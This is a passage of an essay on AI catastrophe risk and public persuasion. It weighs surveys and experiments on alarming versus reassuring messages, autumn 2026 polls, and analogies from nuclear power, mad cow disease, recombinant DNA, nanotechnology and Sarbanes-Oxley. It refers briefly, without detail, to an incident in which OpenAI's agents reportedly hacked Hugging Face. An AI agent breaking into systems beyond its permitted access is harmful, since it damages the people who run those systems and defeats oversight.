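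Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and existential risk came last of six themes, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Andrew Ng described much the same pattern in the British study he wrote about in 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues all work for groups that campaign or advise on communication, but they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

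The test can't show that extinction messages fail, because it only ranks messages against each other. Suppose messages about jobs made 5% more people willing to sign a petition and messages about extinction made 2% more willing. Extinction would rank last even though it worked. Measuring whether a message works would require a comparison group that read no messages, and this survey had none. The survey also used only three messages per theme, so one odd sentence about a chatbot therapist was enough to drag down the whole mental-health theme.

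Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations for the low ranking. One is that people reject reminders of their own death, but Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more concerned after reading such reminders. Another is that people don't engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The research firm Engagious found some support for this explanation in the summer of 2026, when it ran dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script.

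Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the script used in July cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and future dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. But the groups were small, and Engagious made other changes to the script at the same time, including an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. So it's likely but not certain that the real example explains the different reactions.

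If it did, both sides have a problem. People who want to calm the public can do little about real incidents, and those who want to alarm it have relied heavily on lists of eminent signatories, which may be the wrong evidence for persuading conservatives.

### From fear to support for rules

Fewer studies have tested the assumption that fear changes policy preferences. In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 Americans to read a mock news article on AI's risks, a similar one on its benefits, or only a short definition of AI. The articles covered jobs, health care, policing and education rather than extinction. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 and raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21. The article on benefits raised expectations by 0.40 but didn't reduce support for regulation.

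Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a similar experiment with 2,142 Americans. One group read that AI would save energy, another read that it would use as much energy as whole countries do, and a third read nothing. The study measured both beliefs and policy views on scales from −100 to 100, so they are easy to compare.

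| Message | Belief that AI is good for the environment | Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.5 | −4.2 (*p* = 0.069) |
| Negative | −29.4 | +5.4 (*p* = 0.027) |

In both rows, support for rules moved only about a fifth as far as belief did. The abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of the positive message, but that result isn't statistically significant at the 5% level, even with the more lenient one-sided test that Brodeur and colleagues used. When the positive message was attributed to a news article instead of a scientist, support fell by 6.0 points, which was significant. The two texts weren't exact opposites, since the positive one was about energy use in buildings and the negative one was about AI in general.

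Both experiments found that bad news about AI increases support for regulation a little, and that good news reduces it by less, if at all. Support had plenty of room to fall, since it averaged 42 among people in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment who had read nothing. This is weak evidence against the argument that playing down fear protects good policy, which depends on reassurance reducing the demand for rules. It is equally weak evidence against critics who say that soothing talk lulls the public. Neither experiment was about catastrophe, though, and people may react differently when the subject is their own survival.

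People may also want rules without being afraid. In Engagious' first round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies ranged from government testing of AI systems to a "kill switch". Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but accepted it in particular cases. If the wider public responds the same way, most of the support for these rules would remain even if people became convinced that extinction is impossible.

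### Fear without a remedy

Research on *fear appeals*, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, is much older than the AI debate and comes mostly from public health. The main meta-analysis, by Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, combined 127 papers covering about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to about the 61st percentile. The meta-analysis found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and it found larger effects when a message also told people what they could do and that it would work.

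Psychologists call that last element *efficacy*. According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a widely used model predicts that people who feel threatened will try to deal with the danger if they believe they can do something about it. If they feel helpless, they will try to deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or telling themselves that the threat is exaggerated.

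*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute over whether fear appeals work, in which opponents argue that fear mostly provokes defensiveness and is effective only in rare cases. Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study had measured what people did. In that study, adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

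Efficacy is a serious problem for warnings about AI. Someone who fears tetanus can get an injection, but someone who fears superintelligence can at most vote, write to a representative or sign a petition. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). The model predicts that people in his position will tend to minimise the threat. If so, an alarming message that offers no remedy might make its audience more likely to believe the next person who says there's nothing to worry about. Nobody has tested this for AI, but it gives people who sound the alarm a reason to name a rule they want.

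One experiment comes close to testing the effects of alarm and reassurance. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one about efforts to prevent it, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article most increased both people's estimates of the risk and their support for a six-month pause on some AI development. Among its readers, 9% gave the risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of those who read nothing.

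Support for a federal agency to regulate AI followed a different pattern. All three articles raised it, and the differences between them were too small to be meaningful, though the hopeful one raised it slightly more. Its readers found it more credible and were more likely to think that regulation would work, which seems to have made up for their being less afraid. The student warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so it needs repeating. But the result matches what the research on health would predict. It also suggests that fear matters more for drastic measures like a pause than for ordinary ones like an agency.

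### The missing test

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to hear that fears of AI catastrophe are overblown, with or without reasons, and then measured what they feared and wanted. Nor does anyone seem to have tested the effect of hearing this from a party leader. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because every argument about dismissal depends on how people respond to it.

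The closest studies all tested messages that promise benefits rather than messages that dismiss fears. These messages include the articles and headlines already described and a "techno-optimistic" script that Engagious played to its groups. The groups disbelieved many of the script's claims about longer lives, cheaper food and patient tutors for children. That suggests promises can fail to persuade, but Engagious thought the script's arguments were weak, and it was looking for ways to win support for safety rules. Brodeur and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether the source of a message was a scientist or a journalist. That finding may not apply to a president, whose supporters have a reason to agree with him.

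Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not become a strongly polarising issue. They concentrated on automation and the economy rather than catastrophe.

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to design. One group would read nothing. Four other groups would each read one statement: Huang's "0%" without any reasons, a sceptical argument with its reasons, Trump's claim of a hoax attributed to him, or the same claim unattributed. Everyone would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe and say which of several specific rules they supported. Afterwards, the researchers would tell them about a real incident and question them again, to see whether those who had read the flat denial lost trust in its source. Peter Sandman's advice to officials implies that they would.

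Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many, or about 1,600 per group, so a study with five groups in each of two parties would need about 16,000 people. That would be expensive but feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited two thirds as many.

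### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Without that experiment, people on all sides rely on polls, several of them from the weeks after Coxon's resignation. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico survey of over 2,000 adults in September. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published a poll on 8 October. ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. Politico compared people by their vote in the 2024 presidential election, while the other two compared Democrats with Republicans.

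| View | Poll | All | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico | about two thirds | 70% | 60% |
| "Almost certain" that it could | Politico | 17% | about the same | about the same |
| AI is now advanced enough that development should pause | Politico | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| AI is developing "too fast" (other options: "about right", "too slow") | AP-NORC | 64% | about three quarters | about half |
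| High risk of human extinction from AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 33% | 40% | 24% |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) likewise found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The first and last rows may be consistent, because someone who sees a moderate chance of disaster belongs in Politico's two thirds but not in the 33% who told ABC the risk was high. The wording is also vague. One person may call a 5% chance moderate while another means 40%, and a rule worth having at one of those figures may not be worth having at the other. These polls can show that many people are worried, but not whether they overrate the danger.

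Worry also doesn't lead directly to a demand for drastic action. About two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance of destruction, but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least one person in six saw that risk without wanting a pause. Many more, about eight in ten, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, a general aim that is easy to agree with because it isn't tied to a specific method.

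Legislators also care how highly voters rank an issue, not only which side they take. In Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that by spring 2026, the fears that AI would harm the political process and that it would hurt the economy had entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey for the first time, at third and seventh place. So AI had become a leading worry before the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation, and the worry wasn't mainly about extinction.

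### Why high concern doesn't show that dismissal failed

Two thirds of the public saw a real chance of catastrophe, and 67% told AP-NORC that they disapproved of how the president was handling AI. These polls can't show whether his claim of a hoax swayed public opinion, because they don't measure what people would have thought if he had said nothing. If 75% would have been worried without any official dismissal, a result of 66% would mean that dismissal worked quite well. If 60% would have been worried without it, the same result would mean that dismissal backfired.

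Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call for a slowdown and the loudest dismissals all came within a few weeks, so a poll from that period reflects their combined effect. Politicians are also more likely to call a fear a hoax when many voters already have it, so high concern would accompany dismissal even if dismissal had no effect. Many people may not have heard about these events and statements. Most of Engagious' participants still hadn't heard of the Hugging Face hack weeks after it became public.

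The disapproval figure is even less informative, because people can disapprove for different reasons. A teacher in Utah told the Associated Press that she was frustrated by Trump's resistance to regulation. Others may disapprove because they dislike data centres or everything Trump does.

Dismissal could also change policy without changing public opinion. An official who hears the president call a danger a hoax may stop asking for money to study it, regardless of poll results.

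### What the party gap may mean

In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. A 16-point gap in a survey of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Republicans may have taken their cue from a Republican president, Democrats may have reacted against him, or both. If his words had lowered concern by ten points among Republicans and raised it by ten among an equal number of Democrats, the national average wouldn't have changed.

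But the parties already differed before any of this. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that local Republican officials were less supportive of regulating AI than Democratic ones in both 2022 and 2023, though by 2023 a majority of the Republicans supported it too. As Kahan and colleagues would predict, people who distrust government have a reason to doubt dangers that seem to call for more of it, even without a president's encouragement.

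The size of the gap between the parties depends on the cutoff a pollster uses. In Politico's September poll, the gap was 10 points for "moderate" or higher and roughly zero for "almost certain". The difference between that 10-point gap and the 16-point gap in October therefore doesn't show that the parties were moving apart.

Other surveys found less division. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in which two thirds thought the government had done too little to control AI, with almost no difference between the parties. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI, so voters may not yet know which view their side is supposed to hold. That could change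 quickly. Dolan's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to follow party lines in North America, and that politicians could easily exploit this.

A better test would be to ask the same people the same question before and after a party leader dismissed the danger, and to ask whether they had heard him. If concern fell only among Republicans who had heard him, that would be fairly good evidence that he caused the drop, though people who follow the president closely may differ from those who don't.

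## What happened with nuclear power, mad cow disease, genetic engineering and nanotechnology

There is little experimental evidence about the effects of dismissing fears, so people in the AI dispute often argue from history. Andrew Ng blames fear of nuclear power for deaths from air pollution, while Stuart Russell thinks accidents deprived the world of much of nuclear power's benefit. Official inquiries and historians have studied several such cases closely, including nuclear power, mad cow disease, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. The questions for each are what people feared, what officials or scientists told them, what rules followed, and whether governments regulated too much or too little.

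### Nuclear power before Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, equipment failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and turned off the emergency cooling, which led to severe reactor damage. In *Three Mile Island*, the historian J. Samuel Walker calls the accident the most important event in the history of American nuclear regulation. Two weeks after the accident, President Carter set up a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate it.

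In *The Need for Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed the accident partly on overconfidence. Nuclear plants had run for years with no evidence that they had hurt any member of the public, and the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction". The commission wanted the industry and its regulators to assume instead that nuclear power is dangerous by nature, and to keep asking whether their safeguards were sufficient.

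Overconfidence had practical effects. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at the company that supplied the reactor's steam system noticed that operators in an earlier accident had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged his colleagues to send operators clear instructions, but nobody did. In the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, more than 100 alarms went off, and the control room couldn't suppress the unimportant ones. Nearby communities had almost no detailed emergency plans. The commission that investigated the accident also found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it hadn't made overall safety its main focus.

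These overconfident people were engineers, managers and regulators, and they seem to have believed what they said. The case is therefore good evidence that complacency among experts is dangerous. It is weaker evidence that reassuring the public is dangerous, because a company can tell its neighbours that a plant is safe and still train its staff for a serious accident.

The Kemeny Commission thought the rules in force before the Three Mile Island accident had become so long and complex that they could make plants less safe, because everyone came to treat compliance as safety. Regulators had also studied the break of a huge cooling pipe in great detail while neglecting small failures, which are more common and depend more on what operators do. The accident began with small failures. This supports the critics who say that rules built around the most dramatic disaster can miss likelier ones.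 But Pigford, a member of the commission, pointed out in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that the safety equipment worked despite the operators' crucial errors, so the attention to equipment had not been wasted.

Public statements about the Three Mile Island accident first understated the danger and then overstated it. On the first day, the utility played down the accident despite substantial evidence that it was serious. Two days later, officials at the regulator misread a burst of radiation and recommended an immediate evacuation, and over the weekend others mistakenly feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor would explode. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident's most serious health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress. One projection gave an expected 0.7 additional cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles, which means there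 was about an even chance of none.

Both sides of the AI dispute can use this case. People who blame fear for the damage can say that the accident probably killed nobody and that its main effect on health was fright, while those who blame complacency can reply that it helped cause the accident, and so the fright. Both statements can be true, but the disagreement about the rules that followed is harder to resolve.

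### What the nuclear rules cost

A much-quoted 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, summarised in Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, estimated that American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors. Because the estimate excludes interest payments, Pielke attributes the difference to physical rework and redesign, which regulators often required on half-built plants. *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, also blames most of the increase on regulation after the accident.

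But costs were already climbing before the Three Mile Island accident. According to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*, they rose by 190% among the 48 reactors that companies began from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. Reactors that opened after 1979 had mostly been started later, so they would probably have cost more even without the accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* describes a rise of 15–20% in the year to March 1968, with changing safety requirements as one of several causes.

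Regulation could still explain much of this earlier increase. Pielke cites a count showing that the regulator's guides on design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. According to *Uranium Triangle* (2022), campaign groups and ambitious politicians had broken up a close arrangement between the utilities, the regulator and a congressional committee. So American nuclear rules multiplied under public pressure well before the accident. This supports the argument that fear produces expensive rules, and counts against the view that only a shock does.

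*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. Regulation's share of the increase could be higher or lower than 72%. A federal database lists new safety rules as a cause of the rise in indirect costs, but it also lists owners' reactions to those rules, too little time for engineering before construction, and low morale among workers. Safety rules also raised some direct costs, including part of the cost of the building that encloses the reactor.

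Other countries had very different experiences. The table gives Pielke's figures in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity, without interest.

| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 1,000 (1960s) | up to nearly 11,000 (opened after the accident) |
| Japan | 1,300–2,400 (begun up to the late 1970s, excluding the first imports) | 2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
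| South Korea | about 3,500 (begun in 1972) | 1,762–2,061 (begun in 2008–2013) |
| China | about 5,180 (1987) | about 1,300 (most recent design) |

All these countries regulate nuclear safety, so regulation alone doesn't make costs rise tenfold. South Korea built the same design repeatedly, which American companies did not. But Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified figures for the Asian countries are largely missing, and they found that American costs rose even among plants with the same reactor design. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* says people who blame the lack of standard designs are denying that regulation mattered. The two explanations overlap, because when a rule changes halfway through construction, plants that started with the same design end up different.

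Regulation probably caused a substantial part of the increase, though none of these figures isolates its share, and the accident must have caused less than regulation as a whole did. The rules most likely to have been excessive are those that made companies tear out finished work. But regulators tightened oversight to make plants safer, and a full assessment would have to include both any accidents this prevented and the pollution from coal plants that ran in place of reactors.

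### Mad cow disease

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. Cattle caught it from feed that contained the remains of other cattle, and people feared they might catch it from beef. In 1989 a scientific working party called this risk remote but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if its assessment was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance more than the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. Stephen Dorrell, as health secretary, said there was "no conceivable risk from beef", a statement he later regretted, according to BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000).

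On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told Parliament that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. A week later the European Union banned exports of British beef. The disease had killed 77 people by October 2000, when an inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*.

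The Phillips Inquiry found that the government had not lied. The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reports that ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing alarm, and that the inquiry called their campaign of reassurance "a mistake". They also wanted to protect beef exports. The Independent quotes the inquiry's description of people who could see objectively that there might be a risk but felt "in their heart of hearts" that it would never happen.

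That feeling matters because Britain had rules but enforced them poorly. The government banned the suspect feed in 1988 and the use of the riskiest cattle organs in human food in 1989. An inspector or slaughterhouse worker who keeps hearing that beef is safe has little reason to be strict about a ban that seems unnecessary. Nick Brown, a later agriculture minister, told the House of Commons that Phillips had also blamed a political desire for a "culture of deregulation" (Hansard (2001)). Brown had an interest in saying so, since his party had replaced the government he was criticising.

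It is hard to say how many deaths the reassurance caused. The government's advisers thought the first ten patients had most likely caught the disease before the 1989 ban, so more honest statements in 1990 would probably not have saved them. Such statements might have protected people who ate contaminated beef later, when slaughterhouses were breaking the ban.

After the announcement, Britain kept older cattle out of the food supply and destroyed millions of animals, at a cost of several billion pounds. Fewer than 200 people in Britain have died of the disease, far fewer than the worst early projections, so some of these measures now look excessive. But in 1996 nobody knew how many people would fall ill. Critics of dismissal predict that a reassuring government will enforce rules weakly and then take very expensive measures after a shock, and Britain's handling of mad cow disease is their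 best historical example.

The crisis also led to a permanent new institution, the Food Standards Agency, which the trade publication Just Food credits with providing the independent advice that Britain had lacked. The Phillips Inquiry told such advisers not to "water down" risk assessments for fear of alarming the public. It also concluded that "uncertainty can justify action", as The Independent reports.

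### Did lost trust turn Europe against modified crops?

People often claim that BSE made Europeans distrust officials so much that they rejected genetically modified crops. The timing fits, since the first large shipments of modified American soya reached Europe in late 1996, months after Dorrell's announcement. The European Union approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004.

But Europe's strict approach started earlier. Denmark passed a law on gene technology in 1986, and in 1990 the European Community began to require official consent before anyone released a modified organism. Austria banned a modified maize in 1997, and more than a million Austrians signed a petition against the technology that year, although the country had no case of BSE until 2001. Britain had by far the most BSE cases, yet its government was among the more supportive of modified crops. If lost trust over BSE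 had been the main cause of Europe's strictness, Britain should have been stricter than Austria.

For a study published in 2001, Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues asked focus groups in five European countries about genetically modified crops. Participants mentioned mad cow disease (BSE) as an example of how officials normally behave when they don't know whether something is dangerous, and didn't confuse it with the crops. So BSE probably strengthened opposition to the crops and gave opponents a memorable story, but didn't create the opposition. Playing down one danger may therefore hurt officials in a later argument about another, though the harm is very hard to measure.

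### The scientists who paused

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he put off the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold back from the riskiest experiments until they understood the hazards better.

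About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume paused genetic engineering experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned this plan into binding conditions for its grants in 1976. It substantially relaxed these conditions from the end of the 1970s, as experience and new experiments suggested that the hazards were smaller than people had feared.

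Scientists themselves raised the alarm about genetic engineering, and the result was fairly moderate rules that officials later loosened. The public did become frightened. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A board of local citizens studied the question for several months and recommended letting the research continue with a few extra safeguards. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, but none became law. This case counts against the view that voicing fear reliably leads to harsh legislation.

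Historians admire Asilomar less than scientists tend to. Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers reduced a broad social question to a technical one about laboratory accidents, which experts like themselves could answer. They left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. She also thinks pressure from scientists and commercial competition contributed greatly to the later relaxation of the rules, alongside new evidence. The legal and historical scholar Benjamin Hurlbut objects to the common lesson from Asilomar that scientists should decide which future dangers deserve public attention. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists had made public policy in private.

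James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think that the alarm had been a mistake and that the rules had delayed useful research for nothing. No one has documented an illness caused by recombinant DNA escaping from a laboratory, which supports his view. The precautions could also explain this, but that is less likely because the hazards still did not appear after the rules were relaxed. The early rules were probably somewhat too strict, but the mistake did little harm because the NIH could correct it without asking Congress.

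That arrangement depended on unusual conditions. Most of the scientists relied on grants from a single agency, which could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. Companies that pay for their own research, as the leading AI companies do, have less reason to obey a funding agency.

### Nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, tiny devices that would build almost anything by placing molecules precisely. He warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. An essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000 and a novel by Michael Crichton in 2002 brought similar fears to a wide audience. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a leading advocate of federal research on nanotechnology, believed that talk of such dangers endangered public support for the field.

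Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003) contains their letters to each other. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said that enzymes build molecules without them, and that an assembler would only have to bring the right molecules together in the right position.

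Smalley answered that assemblers containing enzymes would need water and couldn't make steel or silicon crystals. If they worked without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, because conveyors and positioning devices would line molecules up precisely enough to prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought very few reactions would work reliably that way.

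Smalley had been a reasoned sceptic until the end of his last letter, where he described a talk to about 700 pupils near Houston. He had read 30 of their essays. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children", he told Drexler. The children's fear had no bearing on whether an assembler could work, and Drexler had just explained that his factories would contain no swarms of roaming, self-copying robots. Drexler warned Smalley that calming the public with false claims of impossibility would fail and expose other scientists to "a destructive backlash".

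Meanwhile Congress was passing a law to increase spending on nanotechnology. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine that took Drexler's side, an earlier version of the bill ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final version, as recorded in the U.S. Code, instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", which scientists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted to a reporter that the group had asked a senator's staff to remove the original study. The Alliance's president called the ideas of Drexler and his supporters "comic relief".

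Keeping the two visions apart helped the field's promoters. Keiper (2003) had pointed out in *The Nanotechnology Revolution* that scientists used one name for two fields, one that might improve the world and another that might remake or destroy it. The second attracted politicians. One congressman, supporting a programme due to cost more than $1 billion a year by 2008, spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Dismissing Drexler let the industry benefit from this enthusiasm without the fears that came with it. It is unclear whether the money was ever in danger, and the letters can't have changed the bill, because they appeared in December and Congress had finished work on the bill in November.

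The change of wording also did less damage than Drexler's supporters expected. The National Academies carried out the study, and in 2006 their panel considered his proposals anyway. The panel was more cautious than either man. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do, and it recommended experiments.

No one has built a general-purpose assembler in the decades since, and the backlash that Drexler predicted hasn't come. Dismissing the fear did not lead to under-regulation, because so far there has been no assembler to regulate. The government still had reason to study the toxicity of ordinary nanoparticles, and the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* lists health and safety among the concerns that the 2003 law addressed. The industry lobbied against an inquiry into whether the frightening version of nanotechnology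 was possible, though that inquiry would have supported Smalley if he was right.

### Laws made after a crisis

Governments imposed expensive rules on nuclear power and beef after a shock, but neither case shows whether lawmakers write worse rules in a crisis than at other times. Legal scholars have debated that question most in connection with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law on company accounts. Congress passed it after accounting frauds ruined the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The House voted 423 to 3 and the Senate 99 to 0, a month after WorldCom admitted its fraud.

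Roberta Romano of Yale Law School attacked the law in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She compared several of its requirements with existing research in accounting and finance. One barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, on the theory that auditors would be lenient with a good customer. Most of the studies she reviewed found no sign that such services made audits worse. She argued that Congress had acted in a panic, with share prices falling and an election close, and had adopted ideas that reformers had been promoting for years, whether or not they addressed the frauds. She proposed making the requirements optional.

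Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in 2007 that she had judged both the research and Congress too harshly. They argued that the evidence supported the law better than she allowed, and that Congress was not simply improvising, because the law had a long history of debate behind it. The law professor John Coffee made a broader objection in 2012. He argued that in calm times a well-organised industry can block rules that would benefit millions of scattered investors, and that only a crisis gives those investors enough political weight to win. Afterwards public attention fades and the industry gets the rules weakened. On this view, making a law optional or letting it expire gives the industry another chance to defeat it.

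The history of the consulting rule gives Coffee some support. In 2000, before either scandal, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission tried to restrict auditors' consulting work, but accounting firms and their allies in Congress forced him to accept a much weaker rule. So if Congress hadn't passed a hurried law in 2002, it may have passed no law at all rather than a better one. But this doesn't answer Romano's point about the contents of the law. If the research she cites is right, the restriction was not worth having in 2000 either, and the crisis only helped a weak idea become law. On either account, the quality of a law passed in a crisis depends heavily on the proposals available beforehand.

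### How far the comparison goes

Four technologies and one accounting law are too few cases to establish a general rule, and they are not a random sample. People remember Three Mile Island and BSE because something went wrong. Suppose officials play down 100 dangers and are right about 95 of them. The other five may lead to inquiries, books and resignations, while hardly anyone writes about the 95, so a historian who read only inquiry reports would wrongly conclude that reassurance always fails.

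A different selection of cases would include some where alarm was mistaken. In 1976 American officials feared a deadly influenza epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and several hundred vaccinated people developed a paralysing illness. Ng could reasonably cite this case alongside BSE.

Each case also had several causes. Regulators in the 1970s faced court rulings and campaigners as well as public fear, and British ministers had beef exports to protect. Nobody can test what would have happened if the agriculture minister had been more candid in 1990. The cases help show how a message can affect policy, for example through careless enforcement of a ban, but they are less useful for estimating how often it does.

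None of the four cases involved a risk of human extinction that turned out to be real. Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, and BSE killed fewer than 200 people in Britain. Kemeny and Phillips could investigate afterwards, and governments could change their rules. The cases are therefore a better guide to how people might respond to a cyberattack or blackout caused by AI than to a catastrophe that nobody survived to investigate.

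## What governments did when AI fears were heeded and when they were dismissed

AI policy since 2023 allows a closer comparison than any earlier technology, because several governments changed what they said about catastrophe within a couple of years. Two predictions about this period did not hold up very well. The harshest rules should date from 2023, when leaders talked about catastrophe most openly, if fear produces harsh rules, and much of what governments built that year should have disappeared in 2025 if dismissal leaves institutions unprepared.

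### Mild rules in an anxious year

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, counted 28 signatories, including China and the United States. The declaration did not require anyone to act. A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely. In the same speech he said that people needn't lose sleep over this and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

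Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, a government body of technical specialists who test new models. It had no power to demand access to a model or to block one, so it relied on companies' cooperation.

President Biden went further with Executive Order 14110, which he signed two days before the summit. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that many. The order also covered discrimination, workers' rights and privacy, so concern about dangerous models had not kept the administration from addressing present harms. The White House (2024) reported that by July 2024 the government had published voluntary guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models and on managing the risks of generative AI.

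In the year of greatest official concern, governments set up a testing body, imposed a reporting duty and issued a lot of advice. This counts against the argument that frightened governments impose drastic rules. But neither Sunak nor Biden was acting under the mass panic that the argument describes, and both wanted AI companies to invest.

### A veto that was not a dismissal

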